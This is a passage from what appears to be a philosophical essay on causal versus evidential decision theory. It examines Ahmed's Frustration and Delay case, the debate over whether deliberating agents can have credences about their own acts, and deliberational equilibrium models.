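With p = 0.5 and c = 0.99, the coarse option of declining is worth $10,000, yet taking Box A and taking Box B are each worth $500,000. Declining therefore has a lower causal utility than either way of declining. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz considers the opposite case, in which an option that leaves the agent's next choice open has a higher causal utility than any of its continuations, and he finds that odd too. In Ahmed's case, the difference arises because the agent has to forecast which box she will take in order to value declining, and she expects that she will probably take the empty one. She needs no such forecast to value taking Box A.

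News values are more regular, since at p = 0.7 the news value of declining is $10,000, which lies between those of the two boxes. The grouping still matters to EDT, which recommends the cash over "decline" at p = 0.7 but ranks Box B above the cash.

The best argument for the coarse description is that it matches the decision the agent faces, which is whether to accept the $1,000 she is offered. It also fits Ahmed's stipulations, which group all the decliners together. And she knows that if she declines, she will do so by taking one of the boxes, most likely the empty one.

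However, she can take Box B now simply by choosing it. Treating "decline" as a single option makes her forecast which box she will take, even though she can decide that herself. Consider the variant from the previous section in which the scan predicts nothing. With c = 0.5 and p = 0.7, declining as a single option is worth $500,000 and the cash option $501,000, so the cash looks better. But Box B is worth $700,000 under both CDT and EDT, and it would clearly be a mistake to ignore this because she had grouped Box B with Box A.

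Another post on Schwarz's blog, *Why would you do that?*, has an example that helps to justify splitting declining into two options while leaving X whole, which may seem unfair. Professor Procrastinate knows that if he agrees to write a review he will never finish it. He can't control his later motivation, so he sensibly refuses. "Agree and finish" sounds like the best thing he could do, but he can't bring it about by agreeing. Similarly, an agent who takes the cash can't settle now which box she will choose in five minutes, whereas declining settles it at once.

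For the problem as Ahmed poses it, the three separate options are the right ones, and dominance does not support taking the cash. But defenders of CDT have to accept the awkward consequence that it recommends declining the cash only if declining it and picking a box are a single choice. Suppose the host first asks "Do you want the $1,000?" and asks the contestant which box she wants only after she has declined. The first question is now really a choice between X and "not X", and under the same stipulations CDT recommends taking the money.

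In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz finds a similar sensitivity in another of Ahmed's examples. He accepts it, because modelling two choices as one is correct only if the agent controls both at once. Gallow is less comfortable with a related feature of orthodox CDT: its verdicts can change when the agent gains new options that differ from her existing ones only in ways she doesn't care about.

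### Accepting one payment and declining the other

A causal decision theorist who accepts the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem but declines it in Ahmed's has to define "free" money strictly. Taking the money must leave her that much richer than each alternative she can identify would, in every state she can't influence. The $1,000 meets this condition in Newcomb's problem but not in Ahmed's. She must also treat the box she picks now as something she decides, and the box she would pick in five minutes as something she can only predict.

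This position is consistent, but it is less comfortable than two-boxing. A two-boxer always finds that she got $1,000 more than she would have by leaving the visible money behind. But almost everyone who declines Ahmed's cash opens an empty box and wishes she had taken the money, and she could have foreseen this before she chose. The causal decision theorist has to say that this near-certain regret gave her no reason to take the cash, because a box still looked like the better bet when she chose.

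Someone who takes both boxes only because of dominance doesn't face this pressure. Dominance doesn't rank Ahmed's three options, so she can take his cash as well, but she then has to give up the rule of maximising causal utility, as Spencer and Wells already have. They base two-boxing on a principle about actual value (what an option would in fact yield) and about what can guide an agent's choice. The agent in Newcomb's problem knows that taking both boxes has the higher actual value. She doesn't know which option has the highest in Ahmed's case, so this principle doesn't seem to require her to take either box.

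This attitude is hard to turn into a complete theory. One idea, which Nozick later discussed sympathetically, is to maximise a weighted average of news value and causal utility. But no fixed weighting favours taking the payment in both Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's case. In Newcomb's problem with an accuracy of 0.99, taking both boxes has the higher average only if the weight on news value is at most about 0.001. In Ahmed's case with c = 0.99 and p = 0.5, taking the cash has the higher average only if that weight is at least about 0.998.

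In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer examine two theories meant partly to recommend both two-boxing and the safe choice in a similar game. In their game, an agent chooses between an envelope holding $40 and two boxes that hold $100 between them, and a predictor places the money to frustrate the choice it predicts she will make. Gallow's theory recommends the envelope. But when Borchert and Spencer double the money in the boxes to $200, it recommends the boxes, although the predictor is just as good at frustrating her.

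In Ahmed's case, the formula they give for Gallow's theory also recommends against taking the cash. If the agent takes Box A, it is worth $1,000 less than the cash, and if she takes the cash, it is worth $489,000 less than Box A. The theory favours the option with the smaller shortfall, which is Box A. For the same reason, it favours Box B over the cash.

Agents who follow Spencer's theory do better at collecting both payments. The theory starts from causal utility. If no option remains best supposing the agent takes it, the theory uses less and less information about the past, which moves it towards news value. In Newcomb's problem it stops at causal utility, because taking both boxes remains best. In Ahmed's case neither box remains best, and at p = 0.5 the theory appears to recommend the cash.

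Borchert and Spencer have a counterexample to this theory too. They let the agent pay $20 for the envelope instead of taking it for nothing, and they add a second predictor, who puts an extra $40 in the envelope and in each box if he predicted that she would pay. Spencer's theory recommends paying, even though paying is then like taking one box in Newcomb's problem, since it costs her $20 and doesn't affect what the envelope contains.

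## Whether an agent can predict the choice she is making

To decline Ahmed's $1,000, a causal decision theorist has to separate what she decides now from what she can only predict. Some philosophers think every deliberating agent has to make this distinction. In their view, an agent can have credences about what she will do tomorrow and what other people will do, but she can't have an act credence, which is a credence that she will perform an option she is now considering. The usual slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction, from which Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) takes its title.

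Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent choosing among several options does not give any of them a credence of 0 or 1. This is fairly easy to accept, since someone certain that she will take Box A seems to have nothing left to decide. The strong thesis, whose main defenders are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, is that she gives her options no credences at all, so she can't even think it 70 per cent likely that she will take Box A. The strong thesis could cause trouble for CDT in Ahmed's case, where the stipulated correlation links the agent's choice to her signature. If she can't have a credence in the choice, perhaps she can't have one in the signature either, and CDT needs that credence to value the boxes.

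### Betting on one's own act

Spohn and Levi both start from the link between credence and betting. If an agent thinks $90 is a fair price for a bet that pays $200 if it rains, her credence in rain is 90/200, or 0.45. Frank Ramsey used this link in the 1920s to define degree of belief.

Spohn noticed that the ratio of price to prize stops mattering when the agent bets on her own act. Rabinowicz reconstructs his argument with an example. Suppose act A is worth $4 less to the agent than act B. A bet on A that costs $10 and pays $15 would earn her $5, which more than makes up the $4, so she takes the bet and does A. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 has the same ratio but would earn her only $2, so she refuses it. Her willingness to bet depends on the net gain, so no ratio can serve as her credence in A.

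Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain the same problem by comparing Ramsey's agent to someone in front of a bank of switches. How she sets the switches reveals her credences about such things as trains and coins. But a bet on how she will set a particular switch just adds a prize for setting it that way.

Rabinowicz replies that Spohn assumes the agent is certain she will do A once she has bet on it. She could be certain of this only by being sure of her own rationality, which the weak thesis rules out. If she only thinks she will probably do A, one could still argue that offering the bet changes her credence in A and so can't measure it. But a bet on what she will do next week would also give her a reason to do it, so the same argument would imply that she has no credences about her future acts either.

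Levi's version treats the act and the bet as one decision. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, and someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she does A. She should be willing to pay anything up to $100, since she can do A and collect. If betting rates are credences, she is therefore certain that she will do A, and so, by the weak thesis, B is no longer an option. The same reasoning removes every irrational option from every decision. A theory of rational choice would then have nothing to rule out, so Levi concludes that agents should not have act credences.

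Rabinowicz objects that an agent can be willing to take a package without being willing to take one part of it. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he should not accelerate. Similarly, the agent may be happy to do A and bet that she will do it, yet refuse the bet when she considers it alone. Levi answers that an agent who considers the bet alone is no longer deciding between A and B, and that she may predict what she will do when she is not deliberating.

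This exchange makes it doubtful that bets can measure an act credence, but a credence that is hard to measure may still exist. Joyce (2002) makes this point against Levi in *Levi on causal decision theory*. He thinks Levi's argument relies on a mistaken model of how to measure belief. Levi allows that an agent could coherently have act credences, but he objects that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

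### What act credences could be for

Neither U nor V contains an act credence. V does contain credences conditional on an act, which are usually defined in terms of an act credence. But an agent might have the conditional credence without the unconditional one, as Ramsey thought. EDT can therefore be consistent with the strong thesis, although Richard Jeffrey's original formulation is not, because it gives every proposition a credence.

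Joyce agrees with Levi that an act credence should never help to justify the act, and he thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it". But he thinks act credences help to explain how deliberation produces action. In the passages that Liu and Price quote, he describes an agent who becomes more confident that she will decide on A as A comes to look better, and who has decided once she is certain. Forming an ordinary belief this way would be wishful thinking, but a belief about one's own decision tends to make itself true. As she grows more confident that she will decide on A, she also gains evidence that she will.

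Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the main arguments for the strong thesis and raises problems for the thesis itself. One problem is that an agent who has no credences about her choice must also lack credences about other things. If Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then he can't have a credence that she will worry. He also finds it odd that onlookers could have credences about his choice when he couldn't, since he usually knows more about his own inclinations than they do.

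In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply that such gaps are common. They imagine a detective, Miss Marple, who was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something relevant, and now she is pacing the garden, thinking it over. Reporting her credence as 75 per cent would be misleading, but she has not yet reached a new one. An agent who is deliberating is likewise revising her opinion about what she will do.

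This reply makes the gaps look harmless but also accidental, because a detective who thought fast enough would have none. Liu and Price therefore offer another explanation, based on what philosophers call transparency. An agent who is asked whether she believes it is raining normally thinks about the weather, not about her own mind. Richard Moran argues that questions about what one is going to do work the same way. The agent answers by considering what is worth doing, and she knows what she will do because she has decided.

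Liu and Price give the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to have it tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a forecast. If she instead asks both questions about today, the second seems only to repeat the first. The guest's phone could keep predicting his breakfast while he decided, but they would not count the phone as part of the agent, since it takes no responsibility for the decision.

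They think much of the dispute is about words. Joyce counts an intention as a special kind of belief, while Ramsey did not count it as a belief. Neither thinks an agent should decide what to do by consulting evidence about what she will probably do.

That shared conclusion is plausible, but it is weaker than the strong thesis, because an agent might have a forecast and properly refuse to treat it as a reason. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) likewise finds that the arguments against self-prediction don't support a complete ban on using it in deliberation. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, argues that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. She compares a would-be marathon runner who has kept only 30 per cent of her exercise resolutions with one who has a 30 per cent chance of getting a place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on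 both, but the first runner would be making a mistake if she treated her own perseverance as a matter of chance. Her record still matters, since it might lead her to find a training partner.

### Whether Newcomb problems are decisions

Stipulated correlations make the strong thesis harder to maintain, because they can imply act credences that nobody stated. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has a credence of 0.3 that the predictor expected her to take one box, and thinks that whatever he expected has a 0.99 chance of happening. Her credence that she will take one box is then 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.304.

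Conditional credences can have this effect without any help. Rabinowicz points out that an agent who has credences in the states given her acts, and in her acts given the states, can solve for the unconditional credences. Let a be her credence that she takes one box and q her credence that the million is there. If the accuracy is 0.99 in both directions, then:

q = 0.01 + 0.98a

a = 0.01 + 0.98q

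The only solution is a = q = 0.5. An agent who is told that the accuracy is 99 per cent in both directions can therefore infer that she is exactly 50 per cent likely to take one box.

Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, at least when the accuracy is the chance of a choice given the prediction. To work out what her choice indicates about the box, the agent then needs a credence in the prediction, which together with the accuracy gives her an act credence. A causalist can avoid this difficulty by stating the accuracy only as the chance of a prediction given the choice. No act credence follows from that, and CDT's verdict never depended on q.

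Jeffrey also came to deny that Newcomb problems are decisions, for a different reason. He had long wanted a decision theory that made no use of causal notions, and Newcomb problems were the standard objection to such a theory. In his later work, he argued that the agents in these problems have too much evidence of a correlation between their acts and the states of the world. On his view, they can't regard their choices as causes of what happens, so they can't see themselves as choosing freely.

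Joyce answered him in 2007 that an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely connected with the immediate causes of her doing it, so by making up her mind she creates new evidence that can outweigh any earlier correlation. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, Joyce says that while an agent deliberates, she can "legitimately ignore any evidence she might possess about what she is likely to do". He calls this the evidential autonomy thesis.

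This does not permit an agent to ignore a stipulated correlation altogether. Before she decides, Ahmed's agent with c = 0.99 and p = 0.7 has a credence of 0.696 that she will end up with Box A, now or later. Joyce lets her set that forecast aside, decide to take Box B now and become certain that she will. From then on, she no longer thinks she would have only a 0.01 chance of taking Box B now if she had had the A-signature, because she is certain of taking it whichever signature she had.

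Her decision gives her no reason to think the scan is unreliable, though. When she settles on Box B, her credence in H_A should fall from 0.7 to about 0.023, since few people who take that box directly had the A-signature. She was free to ignore the evidence about which box she would take, but she still has to treat taking Box B as evidence about her signature.

Joyce holds that Newcomb problems are real decisions and real counterexamples to EDT, so he needs the agent's choice to remain evidence about the prediction. If she could ignore that evidence, EDT would tell her to take both boxes, as CDT does, and there would be no counterexample.

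Jeffrey's view could give CDT a way out of Ahmed's case if the agent couldn't see herself as free to choose between the boxes. She could still see herself as free to accept or refuse the $1,000, since neither signature makes her more likely to accept it. Her real options would then be "take the cash" and "decline", and CDT would recommend taking the cash. But in the original case CDT recommends declining the money whenever c is above 0.501. With c = 0.6 and p = 0.5, for example, the cash option is worth $401,000 and each box $500,000. It is hard to believe that a 60 per cent tendency to take one of the boxes would stop her from seeing the choice between them as free.

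### Treating acts as independent of the past

Some philosophers go further and say that a deliberating agent should not treat her act as evidence about the past at all, and Joyce mentions two. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a causalist, holds that actions change the probabilities that acts normally obey, so the usual statistics no longer apply. Huw Price, who had defended EDT, wrote that free actions are "probabilistically independent of everything except their effects" from the agent's point of view. If so, an agent's credence in any past state should be the same whichever option she supposes she takes, and EDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

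In Ahmed's case, EDT would decline the $1,000 if this independence covered the box the agent takes now but not the one she would take in five minutes. Taking Box A now would no longer be evidence that she had the A-signature, so each option's news value would equal its causal utility. An evidential decision theorist who used independence to justify two-boxing would therefore face Ahmed's objection too.

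Ahmed rejects the independence requirement in the last chapter of his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, sets out the best argument for it that Ahmed considers:

1. While an agent deliberates, the question of what she will do is equivalent to the question of what she should do.
2. So if a fact about the past were relevant to what she will do, it would also be relevant to what she should do.
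3. A gambling addict's past lapses give her no reason to gamble now.
4. So while she deliberates, those lapses are not relevant to whether she will gamble.

Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention. The first step is plausible only if the sentence expresses an intention, and an agent can form an intention without considering the past lapses, even though they remain good evidence for a prediction.

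Schwarz doubts that the two questions are equivalent. When the addict starts deliberating, her past affects what she expects to do. Even once she has settled on something, she may doubt her own rationality and think that she will do one thing although she ought to do another. He also thinks the example is irrelevant, because decision theory needs only hypotheses about the past. An agent who hasn't made up her mind in Newcomb's problem can accept that she will probably take one box if the predictor expected her to, but this gives her no incentive to take only one.

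Ahmed's agent can likewise accept, while she deliberates, that her signature predicts her choice without treating this as a reason to take either box. She therefore doesn't need to pretend that the signature and the choice are unconnected.

### Ahmed's case without act credences

Most of Ahmed's case still holds if act credences are impossible. His causal utilities use p, a credence about the signature, and c, which in the value of X is the chance of a later choice given the signature. None of them includes a credence that the agent will take A, B or X now.

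Defenders of the strong thesis usually allow the forecast that X requires. In a passage Rabinowicz quotes, Levi says that an agent at the first stage of a sequential problem may well have credences about how she would choose at the second, given each of her first choices. Joyce likewise limits his evidential autonomy thesis to acts about which the agent is now deliberating. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn seems to have considered a wider ban that covers future acts. Under that ban, Ahmed's agent couldn't value X more precisely than somewhere between $1,000 and $1,001,000, and CDT would give no verdict. But she also couldn't predict that she would fail to finish a review she had agreed to write, so the ban seems too restrictive.

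The credence p is less secure. Rabinowicz notes that the strong thesis also applies to any event whose probability depends on the agent's present options, as Hájek's holiday example illustrates. The signature is such an event, because taking Box A now is evidence of one signature and taking Box B is evidence of the other. If p is 0.7 and c is 0.99, the agent's credence that she will take Box A, given that she takes one of the boxes now, is 0.696. This conditional credence doesn't settle how likely she is to take a box now, so it doesn't give her an unconditional credence in any of the three options. But it is still a forecast about a choice she is making, and a strict version of the ban would rule it out. She would then have no p, so U(A) and U(B) would have no definite values.

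CDT can still rule out the cash (X), because at least one of the boxes is better than X whatever the value of p. But without a value for p, the agent has no basis for preferring one box to the other.

A causal decision theorist might object that an option can be acceptable without being the best on any way of filling the gap, as the firefighter's middle door was acceptable although another door was sure to score higher. With no credence about her signature, the agent might compare the lowest value each option could have, which is zero for each box and $11,000 for X. This comparison favours X even if she uses the correlation to narrow the range. Suppose that exactly 99 per cent of the people who take each box had the matching signature, as the earlier version of the paper allows. Then p must lie between 0.01 and 0.99, so each box is worth at least $10,000, and X is still better by $1,000.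 The same rule recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so an agent who followed it would collect both payments.

But the rule does badly when the prediction works in the agent's favour. Suppose the organisers put the million in the box she was likely to take, and offer her a sure $20,000 in place of X. If she has no credence about her signature, the lowest value of each box is again $10,000, so under the rule she should take the $20,000. Yet she could take either box and be 99 per cent confident of finding a million dollars in it.

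## Whether the stipulations fit an agent who knows she follows causal decision theory

Suppose, as Ahmed and Joyce both allow, that the agent can have credences about her signature and her own choice. If she also knows that she follows CDT, she can predict her choice by working out what CDT recommends. But the scan already gives her a prediction, and the two predictions may conflict. If they always did, nobody who knowingly followed CDT could face Ahmed's problem, and the case would be a strange test of the theory.

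### Whether the stipulations contradict each other

The stipulations in *Frustration and Delay* are consistent with the laws of probability. To see this, let p be 0.5 and c be 0.99, and let x be the agent's credence that she takes the cash, which can be anything between 0 and 1. Her credences could then be:

| | Ends up with Box A | Ends up with Box B |
|---|---|---|
| A-signature, takes the cash | 0.495x | 0.005x |
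| A-signature, declines it | 0.495(1 − x) | 0.005(1 − x) |
| B-signature, takes the cash | 0.005x | 0.495x |
| B-signature, declines it | 0.005(1 − x) | 0.495(1 − x) |

The entries add up to 1. Whichever signature she had, her credence that she takes the cash is x, so taking it is no evidence about her signature. In every row, the box that matches the signature gets 99 per cent of that row's credence, so c is 0.99 whether or not she takes the cash. The signature determines where the million is, so the table doesn't need to list that. A similar table exists for every other value of p. With p = 0.7, for example, the two A-signature rows would share a credence of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

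In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) claim that Newcomb's problem fails a test of this kind. They say that one-boxers assume a fixed accuracy for the predictor, while two-boxers assume that the choice is independent of the prediction. They prove that both assumptions can hold only if one of the choices is certain. Suppose the accuracy is 0.99 and both choices are possible. The probability that the predictor predicted one-boxing is then 0.99 given that the agent one-boxes and 0.01 given that she two-boxes. If the choice were independent of the prediction, these probabilities would be equal.

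The proof is correct, but two-boxers don't need the assumption that Wolpert and Benford attribute to them. They hold that the choice doesn't influence the prediction, which is compatible with a strong correlation between the two. In the table for Ahmed's case, the box and the signature are likewise strongly correlated, although the agent can no longer influence her signature.

### What she can infer from following CDT

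Now make three assumptions about the agent. She knows her own credences. She is certain that she will choose an option with maximal causal utility, both now and in five minutes if she waits. And she accepts c, so her credence that she ends up with the matching box is c given either signature. Ahmed does not work out what follows from these assumptions, but the calculation is short. Her credence that she ends up with Box A must be:

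Cr(ends up with Box A) = cp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

With p = 0.7 and c = 0.99, the agent's credence in ending up with Box A is 0.693 + 0.003 = 0.696. But at p = 0.7, CDT recommends taking Box B now. Since she is certain that she maximises causal utility, she is certain that she will take Box B, so her credence in ending up with Box A must be 0, which contradicts the 0.696.

The same conflict arises at almost every other value of p, as the formula shows when rearranged:

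Cr(ends up with Box A) − 0.5 = (2c − 1)(p − 0.5)

If c is above 0.5 and she thinks the A-signature is more likely than not, she must think she will probably end up with Box A. But CDT then recommends Box B, because the million is probably there, and she knows she follows CDT. If she thinks the B-signature is more likely, the same conflict arises with the boxes swapped. Only p = 0.5 avoids it. Each box then has an expected value of $500,000, CDT permits her to take either, and her credence in ending up with each is 0.5.

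The problem arises even if she isn't certain that she follows CDT. At p = 0.7, her credence that she takes the option CDT recommends can be at most 0.304. For any p other than 0.5, that credence must be below one half, so she must think she will probably depart from the theory.

In a footnote to the later version of *Frustration and Delay*, Ahmed reaches a similar result by a different argument. He assumes that taking either box now would make the matching signature more likely than not. Suppose her beliefs have settled and Box A has a higher causal utility than Box B. She is then certain to take Box A, so she should already believe that she probably had the A-signature. But in that case Box A is probably empty and Box B has the higher causal utility, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument rules out a settled preference for Box B, so the two boxes must have equal causal utility.

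Ahmed's footnote is only about the state in which deliberation ends. The calculation with c also rules out p = 0.7 at any earlier point when she accepts c and knows she will follow CDT.

An evidential decision theorist who knows that she follows EDT has the same problem. At p = 0.7, Box B has the highest news value, so she too would be certain to take it, although the scan gives her a credence of 0.696 that she ends up with Box A. At p = 0.5, she takes the cash and then faces a tie between the boxes. The restriction to p = 0.5 therefore doesn't count against CDT in particular. It also strengthens Ahmed's comparison of the two theories, because EDT recommends the cash only when p is close to 0.5.

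Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, finds a similar conflict in Psycho Button, a case due to Andy Egan. An agent can press a button that will kill all psychopaths, and she would like this to happen unless she is one herself. She is highly confident that she isn't, and that only a psychopath would press the button. CDT therefore seems to recommend pressing it. But if she knows this and knows that she follows CDT, she should expect to press the button, and she can no longer be confident that she isn't a psychopath. Schwarz concludes that we can't simply apply CDT to whatever initial beliefs are stipulated in a case, at least if the agent's beliefs respond to her own deliberation.

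In cases like these, what the agent should believe depends on what she will choose, which depends on what she believes. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposes a principle that excludes cycles in choice, analogous to principles that Bertrand Russell and others adopted in response to the logical paradoxes. The principle restricts the prior probabilities an agent may have. In Ahmed's case, however, when p = 0.5 the agent's beliefs fit the choice they lead to, so the circularity alone doesn't make the case impossible.

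### The cost of giving up an assumption

An agent who wants to keep p = 0.7 has to give up one of the three assumptions. If she gives up c, CDT recommends taking the cash. She is certain she would choose Box B in five minutes, so the cash option is worth $1,000 + 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $701,000, which is $1,000 more than choosing Box B now.

This is the reasoning behind the objection that CDT should recommend taking the cash and then Box B. Ahmed denies that this combination is a present option, and he also replies that the agent knows she will probably pick the empty box. At p = 0.7, though, she can't both know that she follows CDT, as the objection requires, and accept c, as the reply requires. Ahmed's reply works at p = 0.5, because CDT then leaves open which box she will take and the scan can still be informative.

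The obvious drawback of giving up c is that the agent has to regard herself as an exception to the scan's success. Reuben Stern defends a similar view about Newcomb's problem. As Gallow describes it, an agent should think herself unpredictable to the extent that the norms of practical rationality apply to her. Spencer's approach might also help. According to Gallow, *Decision and Foreknowledge* defends CDT against apparent counterexamples by denying that certain kinds of foreknowledge are possible. To use this strategy here, a causalist would have to deny that the agent can know she will probably open an empty box. Whether she should believe that the scan applies to her is a separate question about evidence, but if she doesn't believe this, she is no longer in the case Ahmed described.

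She could instead give up her certainty that she follows CDT. She would then be about 70 per cent confident that she will end up with Box A, while knowing that CDT recommends Box B. Ahmed's inequality still applies to her, so CDT recommends declining the cash. But Schwarz doubts that the norms of ideal rationality apply straightforwardly to agents who think they are irrational. He compares such an agent to someone who never makes a mistake in finding prime factors but falsely believes that they often do. It isn't clear how confident that person should be in their latest answer.

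Finally, she might not know her own credences. If p is 0.7 and she doesn't know it, she can't tell which box CDT recommends. Many real people are in this position, but it is hard to reconcile with Ahmed's story, in which the contestants explain the calculation to anyone who asks. A contestant who calculates that Box B is worth $700,000 has used her credence of 0.7.

Ahmed gives up much less by setting p to 0.5 than by making any of these changes. He loses generality, because his argument was supposed to work for every value of p, but one coherent case is enough for a counterexample.

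### Two directions of predictive accuracy

In the conflict above, accuracy means the chance of the box given the signature. It can also mean the chance of the signature given the box, as in the earlier version of *Frustration and Delay*. The difference matters to a causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem.

Let q again be her credence that the million is in the opaque box, which is also her credence that the predictor expected her to take only that box. If each prediction gives the predicted choice a chance of 0.99, then:

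Cr(takes both boxes) = 0.99(1 − q) + 0.01q

Her credence that she will take both boxes can't be higher than 0.99, even if she is certain that the million isn't there. So she can't be certain that she will take both, although CDT recommends doing so whatever her credences are. The same is true for any accuracy below 1, if accuracy is the probability of a choice given that it was predicted.

Suppose instead that each choice makes the matching prediction 99 per cent likely. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, her credence in the million is 0.01, and there is no conflict. She is also an example of the exception in Wolpert and Benford's proof, because she is certain of her choice and so has the same credence in it given either prediction, even though the predictor is 99 per cent accurate.

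Joyce avoids the difficulty by splitting the correlation into two parts. In his definition of a Newcomb problem, as Gallow reports it, the agent is certain that she will perform an act if and only if she was in the corresponding brain state. The second part is a correlation between that brain state and the prediction. She can therefore be certain that she will two-box and that she was in the two-boxing state, even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes about that state.

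Reversing the direction of the accuracy doesn't help in Ahmed's case. Suppose that, whichever box she takes, the matching signature is exactly 99 per cent likely given that choice. If she were certain to take Box A, p would be 0.99, and CDT would value Box A at $10,000 and Box B at $990,000. If she were certain to take Box B, these values would be swapped. Her beliefs fit CDT's recommendation only when the boxes tie.

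| | Newcomb's problem | Ahmed's case |
|---|---|---|
| Choice is 99% likely given the prediction or signature | She can be at most 99% confident of following CDT | She can be certain of following CDT only at p = 0.5 |
| Prediction or signature is 99% likely given the choice | She can be certain of following CDT | She can be certain of following CDT only at p = 0.5 |

Even in the top row, the agent in Newcomb's problem has to admit only a 1 per cent chance of taking one box by mistake. In Ahmed's case at p = 0.7, the agent has to think it about 70 per cent likely that she won't do as CDT recommends. Causal decision theorists can therefore treat the conflict as a technicality in Newcomb's problem, but not in Ahmed's case.

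### Conditioning on an option she is sure to reject

CDT rejects the cash at every value of p. An agent who is certain that she follows CDT therefore gives the cash option a credence of zero, and this causes trouble for the stipulation that taking the cash tells her nothing about her signature:

Cr(H_A | X) = Cr(H_A)

The ratio that usually defines the left-hand side is now 0/0. In the table of credences above, x is 0, so the two rows in which she takes the cash contain only zeros and no longer show what taking it would indicate.

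One solution is to treat conditional credences as primitive, so that an agent can have them without deriving them from unconditional ones. She can then have a credence of 0.5 in H_A given X while being certain that X is false. The rule that Cr(H_A and X) = Cr(H_A | X) × Cr(X) still holds, since both sides are zero. But it would also hold if Cr(H_A | X) were 0.9, so she needs some other basis for the value, which Ahmed's stipulations supply.

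Another approach is to take the limit as the credence in taking the cash approaches zero, which is how Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, handles acts with a probability of zero. In the table, Cr(H_A | X) is 0.5 for every positive x, so it is natural to keep that value when x is 0, but this works only because the table already builds in Ahmed's stipulation. If only people with the A-signature ever took the cash, Cr(H_A | X) would be 1 for every positive x.

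CDT doesn't need either solution to value the cash option. It uses her unconditional credence in each signature, together with the chance she would have of ending up with each box if she took the cash. Even if she is sure that she won't take the cash, it can be true that she would have a 99 per cent chance of ending up with the empty box if she did. So she can value the option at $11,000 while giving no credence to taking it. News value depends instead on what she would believe on learning that she had taken the cash. An evidential decision theorist therefore needs primitive conditional credences, or a substitute for them, to say what the cash would be worth to an agent who is certain she will refuse it.

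If this agent took the cash, she would also learn that she doesn't always follow CDT, so she would have less reason to expect to follow it in five minutes. This doesn't affect Ahmed's argument, because he stipulates the chance c instead of deriving it from her commitment to CDT.

### Deliberating until the boxes tie

An agent who starts at p = 0.7 could reach p = 0.5 by thinking about her own inclinations. Brian Skyrms developed a model of this process, which Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses to defend CDT. The agent calculates the causal utility of each option and becomes more confident that she will choose the better ones. This gives her new evidence about the states, so she recalculates the utilities and continues. In one version, she revises her credence in each option O at each step by the rule:

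new Cr(O) = Cr(O) × U(O) / Ū

Here Ū is the average causal utility of her options, weighted by her credences that she will choose them. Suppose p = 0.5, c = 0.99, and she begins with a credence of 1/3 in each of Ahmed's options. Then Ū is $337,000. Her credence in taking the cash falls to about 0.011 after one step and about 0.00024 after two. It converges to zero without ever reaching it, while her credence in each box approaches 0.5.

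The limit of this process is a deliberational equilibrium, a state of belief in which every option she gives positive credence has maximal causal utility given that belief. In this state, further reflection on her own inclinations gives her no reason to change her mind.

Joyce lets an agent use CDT to evaluate her options at every stage. Before she acts, though, he requires her beliefs to reflect the available evidence about what her acts would cause and to be consistent with high confidence that she will maximise causal utility. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, he argues that Egan misapplies CDT by making agents commit before they have processed this evidence. In Ahmed's case, an agent at p = 0.7 fails both conditions. Her preference for Box B is evidence about her signature that she hasn't yet used, and her confidence that she will take Box B can't exceed 0.304.

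The two directions of accuracy matter again when she revises her beliefs. Joyce illustrates this with another of Egan's cases, Murder Lesion, in which an agent decides whether to shoot a king. Thirty per cent of people have a brain lesion that would make them miss. Seventy per cent of people with the lesion shoot, compared with 10 per cent of those without it. Shooting is worth 10 if she doesn't have the lesion and −10 if she does, and refraining is worth 0. At first, CDT gives shooting a value of 4. But as she becomes more inclined to shoot, she becomes more confident that she has the lesion. The options tie when her credence that she has the lesion is 0.5.

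If she keeps the 70 and 10 per cent figures fixed, which Joyce calls "constrained" updating, she is 40 per cent likely to shoot at that point. If she instead keeps fixed her initial credence in the lesion given each act (0.75 if she shoots and 0.125 if she doesn't), which he calls "free" updating, she is 60 per cent likely to shoot. Free updating treats her choice as unrestricted by the lesion, so as she becomes more likely to shoot, she raises her estimate of how often people like her shoot, both with the lesion and without it. Joyce prefers constrained updating for this case but says he has no principled argument against the alternative.

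An agent in Ahmed's case who starts at p = 0.7 and has ruled out the cash faces the same choice. If she keeps c fixed at 0.99, her equilibrium credence is 0.5 in each box. If she instead keeps fixed what each box indicates about her signature, her equilibrium credence in Box A is about 0.49. But the chance of taking the matching box is then about 0.977 for the A-signature and 0.996 for the B-signature, so c no longer has its stipulated value of 0.99.

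Jeffrey suggests in *Decision* that how an agent's probabilities change can show which of two correlated events she sees as promoting the other. In the later version of Ahmed's case, a brain state makes the agent likely to take one of the boxes, which favours keeping c fixed. But with c fixed at 0.99, she can never be more than 99 per cent confident of taking either box. This makes it harder to accept Joyce's (2007) claim in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that an agent is free to believe what she wants about her own actions.

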